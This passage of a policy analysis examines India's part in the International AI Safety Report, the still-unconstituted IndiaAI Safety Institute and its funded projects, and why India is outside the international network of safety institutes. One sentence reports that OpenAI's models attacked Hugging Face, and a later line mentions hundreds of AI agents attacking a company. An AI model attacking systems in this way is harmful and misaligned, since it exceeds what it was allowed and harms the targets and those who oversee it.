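| Openness of models | Section on open-weight models, about 8 pages | Section on open-weight models, about 6 pages |
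| Institutional readiness | Section on societal challenges for risk management, about 5 pages | Sections on technical and institutional challenges and on societal resilience, about 8 pages each |

The themes closest to India's case for the Global South lost their sections, while institutional readiness gained space and openness roughly kept its place. A subject can still appear without its own section. For example, the summary of the 2026 edition covers unequal access to AI by reporting how many people use it. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries, but the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The summary gives no separate figure for India.

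India's two outside reviewers could do little about this. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and civil society groups came in only when there was a full draft to read, which was probably too late to restore a dropped section. Ravindran was on the panel during the planning, but it is not known whether he argued for keeping these subjects.

A good argument for the narrower scope is that evidence about frontier risks is thin and scattered, so a careful synthesis is more useful there than in fields such as bias, which already have a large literature. The UN Scientific Panel can cover the other topics. But "AI safety" then comes to mean frontier risk in the document that safety institutes and AI companies are most likely to read, while the concerns of poorer countries go into documents with other readers. The Global South AI Safety Report may deepen that division even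 if it is excellent. The narrowing probably made the Report better at its main task but less useful to India.

Abhishek Singh, a leader of the IndiaAI Mission, said at the network's launch that the Report identifies the risks of frontier models but that "just identifying the risk is not sufficient". According to Digital Watch, he wanted technical tools and benchmarks to go with the Report. He pointed out that developers test most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages and lacks benchmarks for them.

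This is a little unfair to the Report, since roughly 50 pages of the 2026 edition are about managing risks, including tests and safeguards. The UK commissioned a review of existing research, so readers shouldn't expect new software from it. But he is right about the languages, and Bengio and colleagues agree. They wrote in the October 2025 Key Update that most evaluations are in English only, which limits what anyone can conclude about a model's performance worldwide and may make it look more capable in other languages than it is. This may be the paper's most useful point for a country deploying AI in Hindi or Tamil in schools and clinics.

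### Why no passage can be credited to India

That sentence may not have come from India's nominee, Ravindran. He has said much the same thing about the lack of tests for local conditions, and he was probably on the panel when the writers drafted the update. But the writers cite published research for the point, which they could have found without him, and other panel members from countries where English is not the main language had the same reason to raise it. The writers do not thank Digital Futures Lab or NASSCOM in the update.

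For any passage, showing that an Indian reviewer changed the text would require the earlier draft, the reviewer's comment, and some sign that the writers acted on that comment and not on a similar one from somebody else. Without the earlier draft, even a perfect match between a comment and the final wording would not be proof, because the wording might have been there already. It would also be wrong to conclude that the Indian reviewers had no effect, because a good comment often leads a writer to delete a weak claim, which leaves no trace in the published text.

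The IPCC, the model for the Report, deals with this by publishing its review drafts, the comments on them and the authors' responses. Readers can look up what a reviewer asked for and, if the authors refused, why.

Contributors could also describe their own part, but Ravindran did not specify his disagreements with the 2026 edition when he mentioned them in June, and Digital Futures Lab's May 2026 newsletter covers the organisation's own new report rather than its comments on Bengio's. Contributors elsewhere are not much more forthcoming. In Ireland, the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026) publicises the role of the centre's member Susan Leavy as a Senior Adviser, but she does not explain in it what she advised. It quotes her view that the main finding is that AI capabilities are rising quickly while people do not really understand the effects.

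Australia gives a clearer public account than India of who took part. The Australian government's web page about the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues lists four organisations alongside the country's panel member: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. An Australian official or journalist who wants to know what local experts thought of the draft can therefore ask any of these five. The page does not include their comments, so it does not show what Australia changed in the text either. MeitY could easily publish a similar page for Ravindran, Digital Futures Lab and NASSCOM, and it would be more useful if they agreed to post their comments on it.

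## The IndiaAI Safety Institute: announced, and not yet constituted

India announced a national safety institute in January 2025, but MeitY had still not formally constituted it by early October 2026. In the meantime, the ministry funded research projects, invited partners and advertised for a director. India therefore has some safety research under way but no institute that can test a model.

Official documents have described the institute as further along than it is. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, wrote in its May 2025 call for partners that the institute "has been established". In November 2025, Ravindran's committee called it "recently established" in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). But on 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, listed it in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) among the new institutions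 that the 2025 Guidelines recommend establishing.

The table separates four stages that these descriptions run together.

| Stage | What it takes | Where India stood |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister says publicly that the institute will exist | Reached in January 2025 |
| Funded through projects | The government pays for safety research under the programme that houses the institute | 13 projects in place on 7 October 2026 |
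| Legally constituted | The government gives the institute a formal existence and a settled scope | Still to come on 7 October 2026 |
| Able to test models | The institute has the staff, tools and access to evaluate models and report the results | Not reached on 1 October 2026 |

The middle two rows rely on Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, who spoke at the India Mobile Congress in New Delhi. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported that he said the Mission intends to add projects after the institute's "formal constitution". The wording is the reporter's paraphrase and the article gives no date for this step, but the account fits the job advertisements that IndiaAI published in 2026. The last row relies on Rudra Chaudhuri, who wrote six days earlier that India cannot test frontier models for itself.

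### How the hub and spokes should work

Vaishnaw announced the institute together with more than 18,000 graphics processors for Indian researchers and companies and a call for Indian foundation models. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a plan in which the IndiaAI Mission "incubates" the institute, which presumably means housing and supporting it until it can run on its own. Universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub as spokes and take up projects under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

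IndiaAI gave more detail in the call for partners, which it published on 9 May 2025:

1. An organisation applies and names the areas in which it can help. Universities, companies, startups, trusts and government agencies are all eligible.
2. The institute divides the work among the partners it has selected, according to their expertise.
3. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell".
4. The cells carry out the technical work and serve as the institute's "decentralised capacity".

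IndiaAI extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. It gave no date for choosing partners. A year later it advertised for a director whose duties would include "establishing and managing structured partnerships" with universities, startups and others, so the cells were probably not yet working as a network in May 2026.

The mandate in that call covers research on tools, benchmarks and measurement systems; Indian frameworks for AI governance; training; and preparation for the next generation of AI systems. It does not mention testing models, and an organisation could do all of this work without evaluating a model for release. Ravindran's committee wrote in November 2025 that the institute should also "test and evaluate AI systems for risks", and IndiaAI included model evaluation and red-teaming (simulated attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) in the director's duties. These additions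 bring the institute's planned work closer to what safety institutes elsewhere do.

### What the 13 projects produce

The IndiaAI Mission chose its first eight projects in October 2024, three months before Vaishnaw announced the institute. It picked them from more than 2,000 proposals, according to CDO Magazine. The table combines the magazine's list of themes with the institutions that NDTV and Vator's *IndiaAI selects 8 projects to help develop safe and ethical artificial intelligence* (2024) reported.

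| Project | Institutions | Does it produce an evaluation tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | No |
| Synthetic data generation | IIT Roorkee | No |
| Bias mitigation in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur | No |
| Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune; Mindgraph | No |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIIT Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Center | No |
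| Nishpaksh, for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Yes |
| ParakhAI, for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs | Yes |
| Track-LLM, for testing large language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Yes |

The five marked "No" are mainly about building better systems. Machine unlearning, for example, removes the influence of particular data, such as somebody's medical records, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. That is useful for privacy, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a given model is safe.

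One of the three evaluation tools, Nishpaksh, is meant to lead to a fairness certificate in three steps, which the Press Information Bureau describes as assessing the risk of bias, working out the metrics, and testing for bias. ParakhAI is an open-source toolkit that involves citizens in designing and auditing systems that make decisions about people. Track-LLM, short for "Transparency, Risk Assessment, Context & Knowledge for Large Language Models", is the closest of the three to the work of foreign safety institutes and the only one with language models in its title.

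IndiaAI opened a second call on 10 December 2024, covering watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and management, stress testing, and deepfake detection. More than 400 organisations submitted proposals, and a committee chose five, the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025. It described the five as combining resilience testing and bias audits, so at least part of this work is evaluation. A deepfake detector, by contrast, tests whether a recording is genuine, which doesn't require examining the model that made it. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau highlighted deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity in describing what the government was funding at the IITs and similar institutions.

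The eight and five projects add up to the 13 that Shrivastava cited, so the total had not grown in a year. Both calls had opened before the institute was announced. The projects are good evidence that the IndiaAI Mission funds safety research, but the Mission could have funded all of them without the institute, so they are poor evidence that the institute is operating.

### What the Governance Guidelines assign to the institute

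Ravindran's committee included Abhishek Singh, then a senior MeitY official, and Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the 2024 Carnegie India essay on safety institutes. The committee wanted the Indian institute to be the "main body responsible" for guiding safe AI development and use in India. Its tasks would include drafting standards and testing frameworks, studying new risks, training officials and others, and explaining to companies how existing laws apply to AI.

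The Guidelines also say that one of the institute's functions is to "represent India in international forums such as the Network of AI Safety Institutes", and that it should "anchor" India's participation in such forums. This is the clearest official statement that India wants its institute to deal with the network, but it does not make India a member, and the committee set out no steps for becoming one.

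The committee left diplomacy on AI governance to the Ministry of External Affairs, so it probably meant the institute to represent India only on technical matters, such as by sending scientists to compare testing methods. Until MeitY constitutes the institute, India has no obvious body to do this.

The institute would also have no powers of its own over companies. The committee placed it among the advisory bodies and left enforcement to regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India, which oversees finance. The UK institute lacks regulatory powers too, so this need not stop India's from doing good tests. But a company could ignore a bad result unless a regulator acted on it.

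The short-term steps in the Guidelines' action plan include setting up an AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, but not constituting the institute. The drafting committee probably thought the institute already existed, since the Guidelines call it "recently established" and ask only that it get "adequate resources". If so, loose official wording may have led the committee to leave the institute off the list of bodies to set up.

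### The bodies that MeitY set up in April 2026

MeitY acted on the other two recommendations. Mint (2026) reports that in April 2026 it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy between ministries, and that it also set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group. The group has a wider economic remit than the one recommended in the Guidelines. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists the chief economic adviser among the group's members and reports plans to fund selected uses of AI that can show results within 12 to 18 months.

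The IT ministry's secretary heads the expert committee. Its members include Ravindran, the director of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives of industry bodies such as NASSCOM. So India's nominee to the Report's panel and one of the Report's Indian reviewers both have direct access to the group that coordinates Indian AI policy. This may be the best way for the Report's findings to reach Indian ministers.

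Under the Guidelines, the institute should give both bodies risk assessments, updates on whether companies comply, and policy recommendations. Without the institute, the expert committee can still read the research, including the Report, and judge what a new capability might mean for India. But finding out how a particular model behaves in Marathi or under attack requires tests, and for those the committee currently has to rely on academics, foreign institutes and the companies that sell the models.

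### Two job advertisements and a change of leadership

In May 2026, sixteen months after the institute was announced, it had no permanent head, and MeitY advertised for a director. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) offers a single contract post in New Delhi, with applications closing on 2 June. The director would recruit the team, oversee model evaluation, and represent the institute at home and abroad. The director would also give it strategic direction, "including finalisation of its scope of work", so the scope was not yet final.

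The IndiaAI Mission had also been without a chief executive since Abhishek Singh left MeitY, according to Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO*. Saurabh Vijay took the post in June as an additional charge, while still running the agency behind Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reports that Shrivastava became chief operating officer at the same time. Having a part-time chief executive and a new chief operating officer may explain some of the delay, but the institute had already been pending for more than a year when they took up their posts.

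In September IndiaAI advertised another contract post. IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) describes a role running the Safe and Trusted AI pillar and supporting the "establishment and build-out" of the institute, including its "institutional design". Applications closed on 21 September. The new manager would also lead AI model evaluation, which overlaps with the director's job. Perhaps IndiaAI wanted to start evaluating models before the institute was ready, or had not decided where to place the work.

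MeitY had apparently not announced a director or a founding order by the second week of October. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees), but that sum also covers computing power, Indian models, student support and much else, so the institute's budget is unclear.

### Chaudhuri's case for building it now

Chaudhuri, who had reported on the debate over the network's worth in 2024, made his case for an institute in the Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026. By then he was a vice president at Global Innovation Square, an initiative of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank. He began by noting that in July OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for independent evaluators and for common standards among frontier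 companies in democracies. Chaudhuri expects the leading companies to agree on standards and the main safety institutes to endorse them. India would then, he argues, need to be able to check those standards and the models they cover for itself.

He gives four reasons, starting with the lack of independent testing. No Indian body, public or private, works solely on testing the models that reach Indian users. Officials and executives keep asking whether these models are safe for India and work in its languages, but nobody has the job of answering. He accepts that people are developing Indian benchmarks, but argues that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution that can test models against it.

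This is his best argument, and the record of the 13 projects supports it. A university team can build a fairness test, publish it and move on to its next grant without running it on the models that Indians use. An institute would still need companies to let it examine models before release. The UK's institute has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other companies, and India would have to negotiate its own. In the meantime, the institute could test open-weight models.

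Chaudhuri's second reason is that the armed forces are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting. He argues that nobody should rely only on the seller to vet a system that may inform decisions about using force. He is right about that, but it is less clear that this institute should do the vetting. It belongs to a civilian ministry, and the Guidelines do not list weapons testing among its functions. Much of its value would come from publishing results and sharing methods abroad, which military work would make harder. The defence ministry could set up a separate testing unit and use the institute's methods.

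Chaudhuri also argues that others are writing the rules now. He names the US-led Pax Silica initiative, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and any principles the frontier companies may draw up together. India has a voice in most of these, but he thinks it will have little influence without evidence. Shrivastava shares the worry about exclusion. A week later, after the US and China had agreed to hold their own talks, he argued that India and other countries should take part in the consultations on AI safety rules.

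Evidence probably helps in technical discussions, where a country that has run a test can explain what went wrong. It will matter less in political decisions. India's market gives the country some weight in those talks with or without an institute, and good data will not persuade two rival powers to admit a third. So this reason supports an institute for work on standards more than for diplomacy in general.

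His last reason is that India has only a short time to act. He argues that if it builds the institute quickly and well, India can become the first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks for developing countries, whose languages and risks get little attention in tests designed in London or San Francisco. He says others will define AI safety for those countries if India waits. He does not say how long India has or why a later institute could not produce better benchmarks. Other organisations can also fill part of the gap, including the research network that Digital Futures Lab's founder launched in February. But an early start has some value, because methods tend to stay in use once many countries adopt them.

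He concludes that the institute matters as much as India's Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1948, or its space agency, created in 1969, and that a scientist of similar stature should lead it. His reasons don't require so strong a conclusion. Testing models takes skilled people and computing power, but not a reactor or a launch site. His conclusion also fits poorly with his call for speed, because a scientist of that stature may be hard to recruit by advertising a contract post, and a national commission would take longer to create than a small team.

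### The case for spreading the work out

The first argument for a distributed model is that India's expertise is already distributed. The institutions in the first eight projects range from Jodhpur in the west to Raipur in the centre, and include an engineering centre for telecoms and a civic data group. Testing a health chatbot in Tamil requires doctors and Tamil speakers as well as computer scientists, and a central office in New Delhi is unlikely to employ all of them. Project grants are also quick, so the Mission could fund its first eight teams before an institute existed, and it can stop funding a team that does poor work.

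Sahiba (2024), who works at The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank, made a version of this case in *India's AI Safety Institute* three months before the announcement. She wanted India to concentrate on safety at the level of applications, in fields such as health care, finance and logistics. A language model that is harmless when it drafts a letter can be dangerous when it advises a patient. She also wanted to bring in startups, universities and civil society groups as spokes.

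But Sahiba also wanted a strong central hub to coordinate the work and set the agenda, and she thought the institute should have ample funds and leading researchers. Her argument is about how an institute should work, and isn't a reason to leave one unfinished. Some tasks are hard without a centre. Thirteen separate teams would have the same trouble comparing scores as the foreign institutes do, and a company is more likely to show an unreleased model to one trusted body than to a changing group of grant holders.

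Ravindran's committee made the main case for concentrating on harms seen in India. It advised regulators to put real and present harms first, and recommended a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". A national database of AI incidents would supply that evidence, and organisations could report cases to it without fear of penalties. The committee gave particular attention to children, whom recommendation systems can harm by putting engagement before their well-being, and to women, who are the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

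This is a sensible way to spend limited money. Deepfakes and biased decisions hurt people in India today, while several foreign institutes already study the dangers of frontier models. The approach would also give India something of its own to offer other countries. But an incident database can only record what has already happened. It would have held nothing about hundreds of AI agents attacking a company until they did it, and the first recorded case of a cyberattack on a power grid, or of AI helping someone make a biological weapon, could be a disaster. The committee did list loss of control and cyberattacks on infrastructure among the main risks, and it recommended human oversight, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, but somebody would still have to test whether those safeguards work.

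Even a programme devoted only to present harms needs testers. To learn whether a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot gives children bad advice, someone has to run it many times and record the results before people complain. A modest central team could use the tools from the 13 projects to test the models most common in India, and leave specialist work to the partners. That would address Chaudhuri's first and best point without the expense of an institution on the scale of a space agency.

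The government may be giving more weight to frontier risks. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, covering safety, humanity, skilling, inclusivity and harm mitigation. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* called this a notable shift, because the government had earlier held that existing law could deal with the risks. MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said some threats remained unaddressed and that existential risks "are laid out far more explicitly" than before. MeitY expects industry to do much of the implementation, so it is more important that someone outside industry can check the results.

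## Membership of the network: why India is outside it

India was not on the network's list of members in July 2026, and there was no public sign by early December that it had joined. There is also no public record that India applied, or that the members invited it or made it an observer. The most likely explanation is that the members have admitted nobody since the network began, and India has had no working institute to put forward.

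### What membership means

A member is a government, or the European Union, that appears on the network's own list and takes part through a safety institute or a similar public office. Technical staff do most of the work. When the US announced the first meeting, it expected each member to send experts from its safety institute or an equivalent government-backed body, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

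The network does not appear to have published a rule on admission, so outsiders can't tell who may apply, whether all ten members must agree, or whether a newcomer has to show that it can test a model. In its fact sheet on the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the members would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" in San Francisco. They may have agreed on a way to admit others without publishing it.

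News reports can easily confuse membership with looser kinds of contact.

| Form of contact | What it means | India's position |
|---|---|---|
| Member | On the network's list, with an institute or office that takes part | Not on the list of July 2026 |
| Observer | Follows the members' work under an agreed status, without being a member | No public record, and no public sign that the network has such a status |
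| Attendee | Sends somebody to an event that the members open to outsiders | Unknown for San Francisco and New Delhi |
| Host | Provides the venue or organises the event | Hosted the AI Impact Summit, during which the network met |

It is unknown whether any Indian scientists attended the San Francisco meeting, because the U.S. Department of Commerce did not name the governments outside the network whose scientists it expected there.

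### The meeting in New Delhi

The meeting planned for the AI Impact Summit took place. Japan AISI's annual report, *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), counts it as the network's fifth, after San Francisco, Paris, Vancouver and San Diego. The meeting included, or perhaps consisted of, a session where the heads of the institutes exchanged practical views on how to run the network in future.

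Little else about the meeting is public. Japan AISI does not list the attendees or mention any Indian official. The members had planned to agree priorities for their next phase of work, but they do not seem to have published any from New Delhi. Their paper on consensus and open questions was not a result of the New Delhi meeting, although Japan AISI mentions the two in the same sentence. The paper summarises discussions in San Diego, and NIST announced it on 13 February, three days before the summit opened.

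In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and finished their first guide to good practice in testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide and three papers by individual members, each on a question the network had left open in February. It does not mention New Delhi, though the talks may still have shaped this work.

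Other events in the same week are easy to mistake for the network's meeting. AI Safety Connect, a full-day programme on 18 February, drew around 250 people from governments, companies and universities, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi*. Japan's institute spoke there too. Two days later the council of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that works from the OECD's AI principles, met in New Delhi. According to GPAI (2026), MeitY hosted that meeting, and ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired it. There is no similar statement that India hosted the network, so it is safer to say only that the network met during India's summit.

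Hosting the summit could not make India a member of the network, because the two are separate. The network tends to meet alongside large events that its members already plan to attend, and organising such an event does not bring membership. India had a large say in the summit's programme and declaration, but none in the network's membership. Representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

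The New Delhi meeting was still unusual, as the only one of the network's six known meetings held outside a member's territory. It was the obvious occasion to announce India's admission if India and the members had both wanted to. Five months later, UK AISI listed the same ten members.

### Two arrangements that India did join

On 4 September 2025 India joined the Global Regulatory Network, a group of health regulators run by HealthAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI in health care. Members share standards and early warnings of new risks, and get access to a directory of registered AI health tools, according to HealthAI (2025). The UK and Singapore, which also belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had already joined. Both networks are concerned with safety, but health regulators decide whether a particular product, such as software that reads X-rays, is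 fit for patients, while the safety institutes work on how to measure what an AI model can do.

The other arrangement is even easier to confuse with the network. On 15 November 2026 India signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. The Free Press Journal's headline, *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026), could be mistaken for news about the network, which also has ten members and had the US as its first chair. The network first met in San Francisco, the city in the declaration's name.

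The declaration is mainly about protecting what AI depends on. Its signatories want to reduce their reliance on a few suppliers of critical materials, prevent the theft of sensitive technology, and protect ports, energy systems and communications. They also plan working groups, including one on "AI security and resilience", according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). IANS reports no plan for that group to test models, though it might one day take an interest in doing so.

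| | The network | HealthAI's Global Regulatory Network | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Methods for measuring and testing advanced AI | Oversight of AI in health care | Security of AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains |
| Who takes part | Safety institutes and government offices | Health regulators and partner agencies | Governments |
| India's position | Not a member in July 2026 | Joined on 4 September 2025 | Signed on 15 November 2026 |
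| Overlap with the network | – | Includes the UK and Singapore | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US signed |

Canada, the EU, France and Kenya belong to the network but did not sign the declaration. Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it and, like India, are outside the network.

### Did India need an institute to join?

India's lack of a working safety institute is the simplest explanation for its absence, though Kenya and Australia became founding members without a body of that name.

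Australia had a strong scientific agency to draw on. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced at the launch that the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) was putting 2.2 million Australian dollars a year into research on the risks of AI-generated content. Kenya also became a member, but the fact sheet names no Kenyan institute and no Kenyan contribution to the research fund of more than 11 million US dollars, so the members evidently did not require a newcomer to have a large testing laboratory.

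India could have met that standard in November 2024. The IndiaAI Mission had just chosen its first eight safety projects, and MeitY could have sent officials or scientists from those projects. The HealthAI agreement shows that India can use an existing office when it wants to join an international initiative. IndiaAI signed it jointly with an institute of the Indian Council of Medical Research nearly a year after the network's launch, when India had no safety institute in operation.

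India's lack of an AI safety institute did not rule it out at the start, but it probably matters more now because the members' work has become more technical. The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each wrote one of the three papers published around the Seoul meeting. A ministry official could attend such a meeting, but would struggle to write a paper on testing AI systems without a team that does such testing.

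India's own plans also tie membership to the institute. Ravindran's committee recommended in November 2025 that the institute represent India in the network, and as long as that is the plan, another Indian office has little reason to apply. India was still waiting for the institute in December 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic to set up applied frontier AI lab in India* reported that month that Anthropic had announced a small laboratory in India and looked forward to working with the Indian institute "once it is operational".

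### Does India prefer the UN?

Another explanation is that India wants to discuss AI where every country has a seat. Two statements from the summer of 2026 support it.

On 19 June, India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, said at a session with the two chairs of the UN Scientific Panel that the panel should keep strictly to the mandate UN members had negotiated (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He accepted that the risks of AI deserve "careful and rigorous examination" but did not want them to become the panel's only concern. He wanted it to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI and to their lack of skills, data and infrastructure. He also wanted developing countries to help shape AI governance, not merely consume the technology.

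On 7 July Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that this dialogue "must take place at the United Nations", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He called the UN the foremost place for reaching global consensus and said the Global South has to close large gaps in capacity before it can take a meaningful part.

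Neither the full text of the first speech nor the news report of the second mentions the network. Both men were speaking about UN bodies at the UN, where diplomats from most countries would praise the UN. Their statements also came more than a year and a half after the network began, so they are weak evidence about why India was not in it at the start.

India's conduct is better evidence, and it does not suggest any dislike of small groups. India took the chair of GPAI, then an alliance of 29 countries, in November 2022, as Chaudhuri points out. In February 2026, during its own summit, India joined Pax Silica, which a government that insisted on universal forums would not have done. At the signing, the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the initiative was about whether "free societies" would control the commanding heights of the world economy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-led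 Global Alliance Pax Silica on AI, Supply Chain* (2026).

India seems to choose forums by subject. It wants the UN to host talks on how the world should govern AI, but it will join a small group that offers something practical, such as access to chips and minerals. The network is also small and practical, and Parvathaneni's wish for a UN panel that stays scientific and avoids "policy prescription" would suit it well. India's preference for the UN may explain why joining was never urgent, but it doesn't explain why India would refuse.

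### Did the members want anyone else?

India's absence is less unusual than either explanation suggests. No country has joined the network since its launch, and even Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul text that proposed it, are not members in their own right.

When the network began, its members seemed to expect it to grow. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the ten "initial members", and CSIS described Kenya as the last member "at this stage". The members had a good reason to invite India, since they had made global inclusion one of their aims. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from South Asia or Latin America.

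The network's members do not appear to have made any public call for new members. Japan, which is a member, promised at the summit in New Delhi to expand a different group, the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process. The process is Japan's own initiative on AI governance. In a video message, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the group would expand to more countries, including some in the Global South (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

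Members can also work with non-members. Japan AISI lists Malaysia, Malta and the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, none of which belongs to the network, among its main partners for international talks, but it does not list India.

One can only guess why the members stopped at ten. One reason may be that a small group can agree on a testing method more quickly. Another may be China, since a published rule on admission would raise the question of whether China qualifies. NIST wants the network to help counter authoritarian influence, so the US would probably not welcome that question. A larger network would spread American testing practices further, but it would also be harder to steer.

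The closed list is the best of the three explanations because it explains why every absent country is outside the network, not only India. It does not prove that the members would have turned India down, since India may never have asked to join. India may also have asked confidentially, which would leave no public trace.

### The case for joining

Ravindran's committee is the most official supporter of a role for India in the network, but it did not argue for one at length. Chaudhuri had given more of the reasoning in 2024, when he described views in Indian government, industry and civil society. One group thought that an institute set up on India's own terms would help global cooperation, encourage other countries in the Global South to build theirs, and keep the Global North from dominating the process. Some saw India as a bridge between the Global North and South.

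The practical benefit of membership would be shared methods. The members wrote their 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records and find errors. An Indian team that followed it could compare its scores with those from London or Tokyo.

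The guide is public, so India can download it without joining the network. The same is true of UK AISI's new handbook on the engineering side of testing. But outside readers get the text only after the members have settled it, and they do not hear about the methods that failed. Some material may never be published. Canada's institute recommends in its paper that sensitive details, such as test questions on biological weapons, be withheld. Members may share some of this among themselves, although they have not published what they exchange.

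Members can also influence what the network works on, which could suit India, judging by the recent papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system as people use it, with realistic settings and representative data. This is very close to what Ravindran and others in India want for clinics and schools. France's institute wrote about what to test first when money, computing power and staff are short. It advises evaluators to start with the decision a test is meant to inform, run a light test, and go deeper only if that test shows something. The network's agenda therefore extends beyond catastrophic risks from the newest models, and a smaller member can help to set it.

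In the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Chaudhuri warned that India could become a "rule-taker". Membership would reduce that risk only to a limited extent, because the network's guidance is non-binding advice to evaluators and India has other ways to influence standards. For example, Japan AISI notes that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC held the spring 2025 plenary of their joint committee on AI in India. But formal standards take years to develop, and they may well start from the institutes' working methods.

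India's best argument for joining is its languages. The members can test models in Hindi or Telugu without India, but Indian experts would be better at choosing the questions and deciding which answers are harmful. However, India has little to contribute yet. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that the country "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", as Ayush reported. That is harsh, since the government's 13 projects include testing tools, though these are not yet benchmarks that others use. India has reason to build benchmarks whether or not it joins, and working with the members could help it do so faster.

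### The case for staying out

No senior Indian official appears to have argued publicly against joining the network, so the case for staying out has to be inferred from what people have said about related questions.

The other group in Chaudhuri's essay doubted that India needed a safety institute. Some feared another layer of bureaucracy in a field where several ministries already had their own views on regulation. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because "the 'West' wants it to". Chaudhuri asked why India should copy any foreign model. He imagined something closer to a shared laboratory, where technologists from Kenya or Germany could come to work on uses of AI in farming, water or health.

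These doubts lost much of their force once the government had announced an institute. The remaining question is whether the institute should spend scarce staff time on the network. Membership need not take much. By its own count, Japan AISI has about 30 people, some of them part-time, against roughly 200 at the UK institute and 60 at the US one, yet Japan took part in the meetings and the shared tests. The network has announced no membership fee. The main demand on India would be staff time, because sending two people to a meeting in Seoul would leave a new institute with ten specialists noticeably short-staffed. That is a fair reason to wait until the institute has staff, but not to stay out afterwards.

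A more serious objection to joining is that other countries set the network's agenda. The US promised before the New Delhi meeting to keep advocating for its interests in the network, and the UK is the coordinator. NIST noted that the members' early consensus reflected much of its own work, and the 2026 guide builds on a NIST document. India would join late, with less testing experience than most members. But staying out would not give India more influence over the agenda, and Singapore and France have shown that other members can add their own subjects.

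India has traditionally preferred to work with rival powers without tying itself to any of them. It stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a China-led body based in Shanghai, which had 29 participating countries in July 2026. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could become isolated while others set the norms. Joining the network, where most members are US allies, would align India a little more closely with the United States.

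But India has already gone further in that direction by joining Pax Silica, which is openly about strategic competition. Comparing methods for scoring a chatbot's answers is a much smaller step, and it would not oblige India to adopt American policy. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the Trump administration's representatives rejected global governance of AI at the summit. The US stays in the network without treating it as a world regulator, and India could do the same.

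Some would rather see India lead on AI safety outside the network. After the BRICS group of emerging economies met in New Delhi in September 2026, *The door is open*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, urged India to use the group to shape AI safety. It proposed more training in AI evaluation, a system of audits for AI in use, and shared work on cheaper open-source models. These proposals are sensible and compatible with membership of the network. Like membership, they require a team in India that can test models and teach others to do it.

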